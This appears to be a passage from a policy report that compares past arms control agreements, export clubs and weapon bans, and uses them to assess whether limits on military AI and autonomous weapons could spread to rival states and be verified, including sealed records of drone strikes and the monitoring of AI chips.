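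If there was a deal to talk, little came of it. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described six months without arms control or dialogue. In late September the Kremlin said talks should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, as Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out. Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In one small sign of movement, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the two larger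 powers make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

Informal restraint can outlast a nuclear treaty. The first US-Soviet limits on long-range missiles, from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), expired in 1977, but both sides kept observing them. They also broadly kept to the successor treaty, SALT II, which never entered into force, until the United States exceeded its limits in 1986. A few quiet months in 2026, after the US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapsed, are weak evidence of similar restraint, since loading more warheads onto missiles can take months or years and nobody is inspecting them. In Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms negotiator, expects an informal arrangement to add very little predictability. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, is more worried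 about losing data and a regular channel for talks, which it says will encourage each side to plan for the worst.

### Comparing the cases

| Agreement | Binding? | Verified? | Held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Yes | Reports and ordinary observation | Yes for battleships, until Japan left; some cheating on cruisers |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | No | Massive Soviet violation; still in force |
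| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Yes | Each navy watched the other | Mostly |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes | Inspections until 2001 | Yes at first; collapsed in 2019 |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 | No | No | Mostly, as far as outsiders can tell |
| New START, 2010 | Yes, until February 2026 | Inspections until the pandemic | Largely, with doubts about 2024 |

Five of the six agreements were binding, so we cannot use the table to judge how well binding agreements do compared with political ones. Of the two that nobody verified, the Soviet Union broke the binding one, the 1972 ban on biological weapons, on a huge scale, while Moscow seems to have carried out most of the non-binding 1991 pledges on nuclear warheads. But Soviet leaders wanted biological weapons in 1972, whereas by 1991 they wanted to regain control of their scattered warheads. Moscow may also have kept fewer of the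 1991 pledges than it seems, since most outsiders thought for years that the Soviet Union was complying with the biological weapons ban, and a violation involving unverified warheads could be hidden just as well.

Verification has a better record. The INF Treaty and New START worked well while inspectors were visiting, and the battleship limits held because everyone could see the ships. But inspections may not have caused the compliance, since governments that intend to comply are also more willing to let inspectors in. Relations between Moscow and Washington were improving when inspections of missile bases began, and were very poor by the time Russia suspended New START.

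Saying that an agreement lasted while both sides wanted it and ended when one did not explains almost nothing without some evidence of what they wanted apart from what they did. Mutual interest should therefore be treated with caution as an explanation, even though it appears to fit every case. There is such evidence for Japan, whose admirals argued openly over the treaties for years, but much less for Russia's decision to test a banned missile.

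The six cases cannot separate the effects of these causes, because they differ in too many ways at once. They were also chosen because they are well known, and they leave out failed negotiations such as the 1932 attempt to limit armies. But a single exception can disprove a general rule. The 1991 pledges show that rivals can make deep cuts without a treaty, and the Soviet germ programme shows that a treaty without verification can fail to stop a rival, though neither shows how often this happens.

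### What a wider survey found

Scharre and Lamberth looked at many more attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They first ask whether states want a restriction, which depends mainly on how useful the weapon is and how horrible it seems. They then ask whether a restriction could work, which depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies can obey it in battle, whether each side can see what the other is doing, and how many countries have to take part.

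A weapon's military value mattered most in whether a ban on it lasted. The medieval popes' ban on using crossbows against Christians failed because the crossbow was too useful. Many of the bans that lasted covered weapons that armies could do without. Gas has military value, if only because it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, yet states have mostly avoided it since the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this restraint to the horror of gas and to fear that the enemy would reply in kind.

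They also found that complete bans lasted better than rules about when an army may use a weapon. Between the world wars, several treaties required submarines to warn a merchant ship and protect its crew before sinking it. A submarine on the surface was easy to ram or shoot, and merchant ships could radio its position, so obeying the rule could get the submarine's crew killed. The United States had long protested against attacks without warning, but it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Complicated rules did better in treaties between Washington and Moscow, which involved only two parties and applied in peacetime.

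This is a problem for some of the proposed rules on autonomous weapons. A requirement that a person be able to intervene during an attack might be abandoned in wartime, as the submarine rules were, if enemy jamming cuts the radio link and the weapon can continue without it. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is clearer, though armies may have to give up a lot to accept it.

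Scharre and Lamberth conclude that whether an agreement is legally binding "seems to have little to no bearing on its success", though they still think formal agreements help states to be clear about what they have promised. Of the 44 attempts at arms control in their summary table, they class 37 as binding and six as political or entirely tacit. The remaining one was a treaty that states never ratified. They count none of the six informal cases as a failure, while binding rules against bombing undefended cities and against submarine attacks on merchant ships both failed.

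That comparison has three weaknesses. It may miss tacit understandings that failed, because they can leave no record, whereas failed treaties remain in the archives. Three of the six informal cases are supplier clubs, whose members agree to restrict exports but do not have to give up any weapon. Scharre and Lamberth also class SALT II as binding, although the United States never ratified it. The survey gives good reason to doubt that legal form is decisive, but it cannot show that it makes no difference.

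They conclude that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, and compare it to a promise in the late nineteenth century not to use industrial technology in war. Limits on particular uses may be possible, and they suggest looking at nuclear stability, autonomous weapons and cybersecurity. They advise negotiators to write early bans around a weapon's purpose, because technical details soon go out of date. For example, governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas in 1899, and Germany released the gas from canisters instead in the First World War.

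### Weapons that cannot be counted

Most of the successful verification in this history involved countable objects. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds more than a dozen international nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in the rest of arms control since the Second World War. Arms Control Association's *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020) reports the objection that AI is much harder to quantify and monitor than the weapons in earlier agreements. Scharre and Lamberth accept much of it, because software is invisible from the outside and easy to change after an inspection. New START and the battleship limits are therefore poor models for a rule about software, though technical methods might still make such a rule verifiable.

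Some past arms agreements covered things other than weapons that are easy to count. The Incidents at Sea Agreement governed how ships behaved, so a captain did not need to know why the other ship had turned. The Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons made from germs, which are as hard to count as software, and the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention, which is probably the best historical warning about an unverified ban on a type of military AI.

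The 1991 pledges covered physical weapons that inspectors might have counted, but neither side asked to count them. This suggests that rivals can sometimes do without verification when each wants to get rid of a weapon anyway, but no major power today wants to get rid of autonomous weapons.

Some bans on ordinary weapons have also lasted without inspections. Armies have mostly kept to the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, and no army has fielded the blinding lasers that governments banned in 1995. A violation of either ban would probably be discovered, because doctors would see the injuries. A drone strike leaves the same wounds whether an officer or a program chose the target, so a ban on autonomous targeting would lack even this check.

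The INF Treaty partly avoided the problem by banning every missile in a certain range instead of trying to identify the nuclear ones. Scharre and Lamberth suggest a similar approach to swarms of small drones that attack people, in which governments would ban all small armed drones, whatever software they carry. Such a ban would be far easier to check than a ban on autonomous drones alone. But governments would have to give up much more than they would have when Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022, because Russia and Ukraine have since come to depend on small armed drones, and other armies are buying them.

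## Past agreements begun by a group of like-minded states

Washington and Moscow negotiated most of their arms agreements with each other from the start, but the American declaration on military AI began among partners. Agreements that like-minded states wrote first and later offered to others are therefore a closer test of whether the declaration's rules might spread. The best evidence is a country changing its conduct while it was still a rival, since a government that has just made peace may sign many agreements for other reasons.

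### The missile exporters' club

Five Western governments began talks in 1983 on how to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Canada and Japan joined them, and the group reached an interim agreement in 1985, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). In 1987 the seven announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement rather than a treaty. Members apply shared guidelines to a shared list of equipment. Under the strictest guideline, they should refuse nearly all sales of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more. The founders gave up some exports but none of their own missiles.

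The Soviet Union endorsed the regime's aims in 1990, as the Cold War was ending, and Russia joined in 1995, after the United States had used both penalties and rewards. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on a Russian space company that had agreed to sell India rocket engines and the technology to make them. The next year Russia agreed to withhold the technology, and the United States let it compete for commercial satellite launches and paid it to work on the space station. By then Boris Yeltsin's government wanted Western money and a place in Western institutions, so Russia's decision to join is weak evidence about rivals. Russian firms also supplied missile technology to Iran in the late 1990s, which raised doubts about whether Moscow could or would enforce the rules. Russia stayed in the regime after invading Ukraine in 2022, but membership is a small burden for a country that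 has its own missiles and would rather few others did.

China is a better test because it was never a partner of the founders, whereas Russia briefly was. The United States imposed sanctions in 1991 over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan and lifted them in 1992, after China promised to follow the guidelines. It imposed new ones in 1993 after concluding that China was still supplying missile parts. The penalties came from American law because the regime itself has none, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017).

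In November 2000 China promised not to help other countries build ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. In return the United States waived some sanctions and agreed to resume considering licences to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets. China published its list of controlled exports in 2002. It has stopped selling complete missile systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*.

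China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 2004. A single objection can keep a country out, and the members failed to agree that year. They did not consider the application in 2005 because they still doubted that China was keeping its promises, according to interviews with American and British officials reposted by China Digital Times. China had nevertheless consulted the regime's guidelines and equipment list when it wrote its own export rules, according to a passage from the Chinese newspaper Global Times quoted in *China and the MTCR* (2021). Such borrowing would show that a voluntary text written by allies had influenced a country outside the group. But it took a decade of sanctions as penalties and satellite launches as rewards, and the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI offers no such penalties or rewards.

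Countries outside the regime have also had a reason to follow its rules. Israel and some others promised the United States that they would, which exempts them from possible American sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*.

Competition with outsiders can also weaken a club's rules. China sold armed drones to several countries that could not buy them from the United States. In 2020 the United States announced that it would no longer apply the strictest guideline to slower drones, although the other members had not agreed to change it. SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, discusses such unilateral reinterpretations as part of the regime's legitimacy problem. If a few allies agreed not to export a type of autonomous weapon while China went on selling it, their manufacturers would soon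 ask for the same exception.

### The nuclear exporters' club

The Nuclear Suppliers Group included Cold War rivals from the beginning. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year the United States, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met the Soviet Union in London to discuss conditions for nuclear exports, and in 1978 the group published voluntary guidelines. The United States and the Soviet Union still had thousands of warheads aimed at each other, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons.

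Some of the hardest arguments were between allies. The Soviet Union was willing to make buyers open all their nuclear sites to inspectors, while France and West Germany, which had reactors to sell, resisted. Allies may be competitors on exports, so they do not always agree more easily than rivals on that subject.

The Soviet Union helped to write the guidelines, which shows that rivals can agree on a voluntary text when the burden falls mainly on other countries. The United States, Russia and China might likewise find it easier to agree not to sell autonomous weapons to armed groups than to limit their own weapons. But because a rival helped to write the guidelines, the group is not evidence that allied rules spread to rivals.

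China joined the group in 2004, the same year it failed to get into the MTCR. American officials called its application a positive step, though Arms Control Today reported that they still worried about Chinese exports. China was then a competitor of the United States with fast-growing trade ties, not an open adversary. Membership did not stop China from later building at least four more reactors in Pakistan, an important partner. The guidelines would normally forbid this because Pakistan does not open all its nuclear sites to inspection, but China said an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered the reactors.

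### The landmine ban

By the mid-1990s, talks in the CCW had produced only modest limits on anti-personnel mines, because every party could block a decision. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. A coalition of small and middle powers wrote the treaty with campaigners' help, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Some advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons would like to negotiate outside the CCW in the same way.

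Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". They must destroy their stocks within four years and cannot attach reservations. The treaty now binds 162 countries, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The United States, Russia and China never joined. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), an annual report from the campaign behind the ban, says that 94 members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. So the binding treaty was also deep, at least for members with large stocks.

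The Mine Ban Treaty's effect on states that have not joined is harder to judge. The Monitor lists 12 countries that still make anti-personnel mines or reserve the right to, and only four of them appear to be actively producing or developing any. Human Rights Watch (2024), which helped to found the campaign, credits the treaty with a drop in production and a "virtual end" to trade. Part of the reason is that most governments can no longer legally buy the mines. But the United States stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty opened for signature, so the treaty cannot have caused that decision. Public revulsion at the weapon may have led to both the treaty and the end of US exports.

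American policy since then has changed with almost every president:

| Date | President | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | George H. W. Bush | Stops exports |
| 1990s | Bill Clinton | Supports a worldwide ban, but stays out of the treaty because of Korea |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Drops the aim of joining, and allows mines with a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism anywhere |
| 2014 | Barack Obama | Rules out use except on the Korean Peninsula |
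| 2020 | Donald Trump | Allows self-destructing or self-deactivating mines anywhere |
| 2022 | Joe Biden | Restores the limit to Korea, then sends mines to Ukraine in 2024 |
| 2025 | Donald Trump | Orders a new policy without geographic limits |

American practice changed much less. The last confirmed large-scale use of anti-personnel mines by American forces was in 1991, when they laid 117,634 in Iraq and Kuwait, according to FCNL, a Quaker lobby group. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, counts one isolated use in Afghanistan in 2002 and no new production. This restraint continued under two presidents whose policies allowed wider use, which fits the view that the ban had made the weapon disreputable. It also fits the simpler explanation that the United States mostly fought weaker enemies in those years, with control of the air, and had little need for defensive minefields.

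The war in Ukraine offered a partial test of those two explanations. When Russian infantry were advancing in late 2024, the Biden administration sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines despite its own policy. A year later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the new policy and called the weapon a "force multiplier", according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. In March 2026, weapons experts reported American anti-vehicle mines near a village in Iran. The treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines, but the system that scatters them can also carry anti-personnel mines. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask which munitions the United States had used. The stigma seems to have weakened once the mines became useful again.

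Russia has shown no similar restraint. The Monitor has identified at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine that Russian forces have used in Ukraine since 2022, including some made as recently as 2021. Russia had abstained for many years on the UN's annual resolution supporting the treaty, but in 2024 it cast the only vote against it.

The United States, Russia and China all joined a weaker set of binding rules on mines, the CCW's amended landmine protocol of 1996. The protocol restricts how armies may design and use mines but does not ban them outright, and it did not prevent Russia from mining Ukraine on a huge scale. The choice in Geneva and Ottawa was between a treaty that the main military powers would accept and one that required much more of its members.

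### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Norway led a similar effort against cluster munitions, which scatter small explosives over a wide area. The resulting convention, signed in 2008, had 111 parties in 2025, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025). Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use by any of them since the convention's adoption. The United States, Russia and China again stayed out, but in 2009 they were in Geneva trying to conclude what Human Rights Watch's *Russia/Georgia* (2009) called a "far weaker treaty". That attempt failed in 2011, after many supporters of the full ban refused to endorse a lower standard.

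That episode is some evidence of influence, since the three powers had shown little interest in new limits before the campaign for a ban gained support. The United States also promised in 2008 to stop using all but the most reliable cluster munitions within ten years, but it dropped the deadline in 2017. Between July 2023 and October 2024, it announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Russia has used both old and newly developed cluster munitions there.

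Governments that never joined the ban on cluster munitions are also trading these weapons more, which helps them rebuild supplies. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026) reports evidence that North Korea has supplied Russia, and says that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has had the least visible effect on outsiders. At the UN, 122 states voted to adopt it in 2017, and more than 70 have become parties. The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, and none has joined. No NATO member has joined either, although nearly all of them accepted the landmine ban. China has since enlarged its arsenal, and the other nuclear powers have been modernising theirs. The treaty's members had no nuclear weapons when they joined, so few of them had to change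 much. Supporters expect the treaty to discredit nuclear weapons over decades, and nine years is a short time to judge it by.

These treaties had less effect on states that did not join when the weapon had greater military value. Mines were a minor part of most large armies' plans in the 1990s, cluster munitions mattered more, and nuclear deterrence is central to the security of the states that rely on it. Scharre and Lamberth found the same link between military value and failed bans in their wider survey. Autonomous weapons are probably closer in military value to cluster munitions than to mines, and the war in Ukraine is increasing that value.

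### How rules reached outsiders

| Agreement | Form | Response of Moscow and Beijing | Rivals of the founders at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Voluntary | Russia joined; China copied many of the rules | Russia hardly; China partly |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Voluntary | The Soviet Union co-founded it; China joined in 2004 | The Soviet Union yes; China partly |
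| Landmine ban | Treaty | Neither joined; Russia uses mines heavily | Not a bloc of rivals, but Russia later fought a member |
| Cluster munitions ban | Treaty | Neither joined; both sought a weaker treaty | Not a bloc of rivals |
| Nuclear weapons ban | Treaty | Neither joined; China enlarged its arsenal | The United States stayed out too |

Claim B, that agreements among allies do not spread to rivals, is too strong. China never joined the MTCR but wrote rules modelled partly on it into its own export controls. However, no hostile power in these five cases accepted an agreement that others had written and that required it to give up a weapon it wanted. The cases support claim B if it is limited to agreements of that kind, though five well-known cases cannot establish a general rule.

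Inducements worked best for limiting exports. The United States could offer China satellite launches and threaten to withhold trade, and both governments could see whether missiles had been shipped. The same method would require larger inducements for autonomous weapons, because a country demands more in return for disarming than for forgoing a sale. American officials also have many other uses for the few things that Beijing wants from them, such as advanced chips.

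Stigma takes far fewer resources and can influence a country that wants nothing from the treaty's members. It works through voters, journalists, investors and soldiers who do not want to be associated with the weapon, so it has more ways to take effect in the United States than in Russia. The American case suggests that stigma can delay a return to a weapon for years but may not last through a war in which the weapon looks useful. Software may also be harder to stigmatize than mines. A photograph of a child who has stepped on a mine needs no explanation, but few people who see the damage from a drone strike could tell whether a person had chosen the target.

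Russia joined the MTCR in large part because its relations with the West had improved. A rival could likewise sign a declaration on military AI when it wants closer ties with the West for other reasons. That would give allies a reason to keep the declaration up to date and open to new signatories, even if neither Russia nor China is likely to sign it soon.

### The members that left

Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention on 6 March 2025. According to the ICRC, no state had previously withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty. On 18 March the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine ban, and in April Finland said it intended to leave too. The Baltic states' withdrawals from the landmine ban took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February.

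The four ministers said the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister conceded that the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted more ways to prepare for one. The military case for leaving had not been obvious even to the armed forces. The Monitor notes that in January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving, and their commander said more modern weapons could do the job better. Estonia's commander said in December 2024 that there was no need to leave at that point, and in 2022 the Finnish forces had not considered mines a critical capability.

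These assessments may have changed for good reasons. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a report by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, attributes Finland's reversal mainly to a new view of Russian tactics based on the fighting in Ukraine, and also mentions political shifts in Finland and the United States. But Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the treaty, so the threat explains why leaving became attractive but did not force every government to leave.

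The withdrawals count against the argument that a treaty will hold where a voluntary pledge would not. These five countries had condemned Russia's use of mines and had voted for the treaty at the UN. They legally gave up a binding commitment because of what Russia, a non-member, was doing. The remaining members expressed "regret" in their final report, and several Latin American countries and New Zealand complained that this was too mild. If a ban on autonomous weapons put the same five countries at a disadvantage against Russia, there is little reason to think they would be more likely to stay in it.

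Still, the treaty slowed the five European governments more than a policy would have. Hegseth set aside the American limits with a memo, but the European governments had to go through their parliaments and then give six months' notice. Finland had also destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012. It now plans to buy a million new ones for €100 million, with production starting in 2028, according to *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026). Most of that delay comes from having destroyed the stockpile. An army that had deleted its autonomous targeting software could perhaps reinstall it within days, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cause a similar delay unless it also covered the drones.

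The treaty does not allow a country at war to withdraw, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was "suspending" the treaty until the end of the war, arguing that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which it joined. The other members answered that the treaty allows no suspension, but the Monitor has found evidence that Ukrainian forces use the mines. No government has been eager to punish a country that is defending itself. Legal obligation gave critics a clear standard to cite but no way to make Ukraine comply. Thailand relied on the same standard when it used the treaty's procedure to demand an explanation from Cambodia over mines on their border.

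Different wording could reduce this pressure. The landmine ban forbids members to use mines even against an invader who uses them, so a government that wants to respond with mines has to leave the treaty or break it. A treaty that bound its members only towards each other, as CCW protocols can, would avoid this problem. But members would then have to keep stockpiles, and the treaty would lose the requirement to destroy them, which made the landmine ban hardest to reverse.

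## Whether limits on military AI can be verified

Rivals who distrust each other can still keep an agreement if each would discover the other's cheating soon enough to respond. Whether they would is a technical question about what traces a violation would leave and whether the other side could find them. If violations would be hard to detect, even a government that means to comply has a reason to keep some banned weapons in reserve. Battleships and missile silos were easy to see, but whether a weapon violates a ban on autonomous weapons might depend on a few lines of code.

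The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), the physicist Jürgen Altmann accepts that nobody can prove in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself, but argues that inspectors could determine afterwards whether a person controlled an attack.

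Altmann also warns that governments sometimes use doubts about verification as a pretext. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1999, after a debate in which verification was a major issue. The National Academies examined the technical problems for the government in reports published in 2002 and 2012, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty.

### Two identical drones

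Two drones can have the same airframe, camera, radio, processor and explosive charge but differ in whether they need human approval to strike. Suppose both can fly along a road and recognise tanks. When the first finds a tank, it sends a picture to an operator and waits for approval, while the second strikes immediately. Only the second is operating as an autonomous weapon, but an engineer could turn one into the other by changing a setting. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that the conversion could be as simple as throwing a software switch.

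An inspector could learn something from each kind of evidence, but not enough to tell the drones apart with confidence before a strike:

| Evidence | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Whether the drone carries weapons, cameras, a radio and a processor able to recognise targets | Whether the software waits for approval |
| Communications links | Whether the drone and its operator exchanged signals around the time of a strike | What encrypted signals meant, or whether the drone needed them |
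| Tests | Whether the army has practised attacks without operators | What it has tried in simulations or small secret trials |
| Training records | How many operators the army has and how it teaches them to judge targets; what data engineers used to train the software | Whether the army would bypass its operators in a war |
| Logs kept after a strike | Whether an operator approved that strike, and when | Whether the drone could have attacked alone, or will next time |

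A drone's hardware rarely shows whether a human approves its strikes. A drone without a receiver cannot wait for an operator's approval, but one with a working radio may still run software that doesn't wait. Its communications can also be ambiguous evidence. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* explains that autonomous weapons can in theory work without a constant link, so a drone that keeps finding new targets through heavy jamming is probably choosing them itself. But a drone that hits one tank after losing its signal may be acting on an approval it received before the loss.

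Gubrud and Altmann expect effective autonomous weapons to need extensive trials without human control, which an army would struggle to hide on a large scale. This is more reassuring about swarms than about two drones that differ only in whether a person must approve a strike. Trials of the drone that needs approval would also test how well the other can find, follow and hit a tank, leaving out only the decision to strike without approval.

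Inspectors could instead try to read the software. Altmann thinks armed forces would find this far too intrusive, and they could install a new version as soon as the inspectors left.

Inspectors under the INF Treaty solved a problem that seems similar to verifying limits on military AI. The banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, but a detector could tell them apart by the neutrons from their warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Software has no such physical signature. Researchers can study the inner workings of an AI model, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the methods for doing so do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

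A rule's wording can make inspection harder. Under the reading that governments put on record in September 2026, a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it "is capable of" doing. To clear the first drone, inspectors would have to show that it has no hidden autonomous mode, which Gubrud and Altmann consider virtually impossible. A ban on all armed drones would avoid this problem, but Altmann counted around 40 countries with such drones by 2024 and doubted they would give them up soon.

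### Telling weapons apart without giving away secrets

An army also has reasons to stop outsiders from inspecting either drone closely. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe analyse this conflict between detection and secrecy using two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much checking a limit requires. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it, which determines how many other secrets an inspector might learn.

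Vaynman and Volpe divided 24 weapons technologies into 29 cases, because some technologies changed over time. Long-range missiles, for example, became easier to limit once observers could tell them from space rockets. In 1964, American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because both countries launched missiles and spacecraft with similar rockets from similar pads. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and used well-known launch sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

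Civilian and military nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, since the same equipment can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. However, nuclear technology is largely separate from the rest of an armed force, so countries could admit inspectors without revealing much about their tanks and aircraft. Inspecting warships would reveal more, because navies use them for many purposes, but the ships' guns and armour are easy to recognise, so foreign intelligence could do most of the checking.

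Vaynman and Volpe call the remaining combination the "dead zone", where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one, and the Soviet Union wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. Inspecting spacecraft closely enough to tell whether they were weapons would have exposed secrets about other American forces. Vaynman and Volpe place drones in the dead zone from 2006, after cheap civilian models spread, and expect military AI to belong there too.

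Their prediction about AI is plausible but goes beyond their data. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, a category that would include most military AI. The dead zone contains five cases, and they record no attempt at an agreement for one of them, motor vehicles. They also mainly ask whether observers can distinguish military equipment from civilian. Both drones in the example are military, so even knowing exactly which drones belonged to the army would not reveal which one needs approval.

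Inspections could expose military secrets. If an army used the same target-recognition software in its drones, missiles and aircraft, an inspector who studied one drone could learn how to deceive all three. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states may do better to regulate how armed forces use AI than what AI they possess, although a state could then respond to a violation only after it had done damage.

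### Proving human control after a strike

Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to check behaviour without revealing much about the weapon. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favour a ban. Their 2013 scheme, which Altmann updated in 2024, would work as follows:

1. When an operator orders an attack, the control station saves the video and data on the operator's screen, a recording of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The army keeps this record.
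2. A program converts the record into a short code called a cryptographic hash. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different code, and nobody could reconstruct the record from the code.
3. A tamper-proof "glass box", whose hardware and software all parties can examine, stores the code and the time of the order. The station also sends them to a second glass box on the drone.
4. The drone's glass box records when the weapon fired, along with a code for the drone's own data.
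5. Inspectors from an international body collect the codes during visits or over a secure connection.
6. Months later, the inspectors select some attacks and request the original records. They compute the codes again, and a match shows that nobody has altered a record since the glass box stored its code.

The order at the control station must come before the shot, and the station's code on the drone shows that the drone and station were in contact. Inspectors could investigate attacks chosen at random or ones that look suspicious, for example because a drone reacted faster than a person could or a swarm split into more groups than its operators could plausibly control.

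The main attraction is that the army reveals only meaningless codes during the fighting. Altmann expects inspectors to wait months, but probably not much more than a year, to see the records themselves. The software already exists, and armies routinely record remote-controlled attacks, so Altmann considers the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. This is more plausible for large drones than for cheap ones that armies use up in great numbers. A drone that destroys itself in an attack would also have to send its data to the control station first.

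A record can be false even if a matching code shows that it has not changed, because an army might have fed staged video into the control station before the glass box sealed it. Even an accurate record would not show whether the person who pressed the button had thought about the target. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to have enough information to identify fighters and civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. That standard is demanding for armies that already use software to suggest targets, and a video of someone's hands would not show whether a commander had met it.

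An army could also use unregistered drones with no glass boxes. To detect this, inspectors would have to compare the sealed codes with outside evidence of attacks, such as witness accounts and online videos. In a large war they might struggle to tell which drone had hit which vehicle, and they would need access to bases that the enemy was trying to bomb.

Jamming creates a further problem, because the drone needs a working link to receive the code from the control station. A drone that lost contact would have to hold fire or leave a gap in its records. Armies want autonomy partly so that drones can attack when the link fails. But if the treaty excused gaps, an army could claim that the enemy had jammed the link during every questionable attack.

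The scheme also verifies only how armies use drones, not what the drones could do. An army could comply for years, then switch thousands of drones to autonomous attack on the first day of a major war, which might end before inspectors asked for any records. Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that sealed records, routine inspections and national intelligence together would deter cheating, because the military benefits are "uncertain and hypothetical". The benefits look less hypothetical now that jamming is routine in the war in Ukraine.

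Nobody has yet shown that the whole system works in practice. Altmann calls for simulations, hardware trials and a systematic study of ways to cheat. Governments could begin without a treaty, since Altmann suggests a trusted intermediary could hold the codes under a voluntary arrangement. Two rivals could try this on one type of drone and learn whether the records were convincing before committing to a ban.

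### Monitoring chips and data centres

Most recent work on verifying AI agreements is instead about how to check the development and use of the largest AI models. Training them takes thousands of specialised chips that use large amounts of electricity, so inspectors have something physical to monitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into checking what states say they are doing with their chips and looking for undeclared chips or activities.

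Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that copy data travelling between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A state could fool one of these, but fooling several at once would be harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would capture the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips, so inspectors could later compare it with the declared work.

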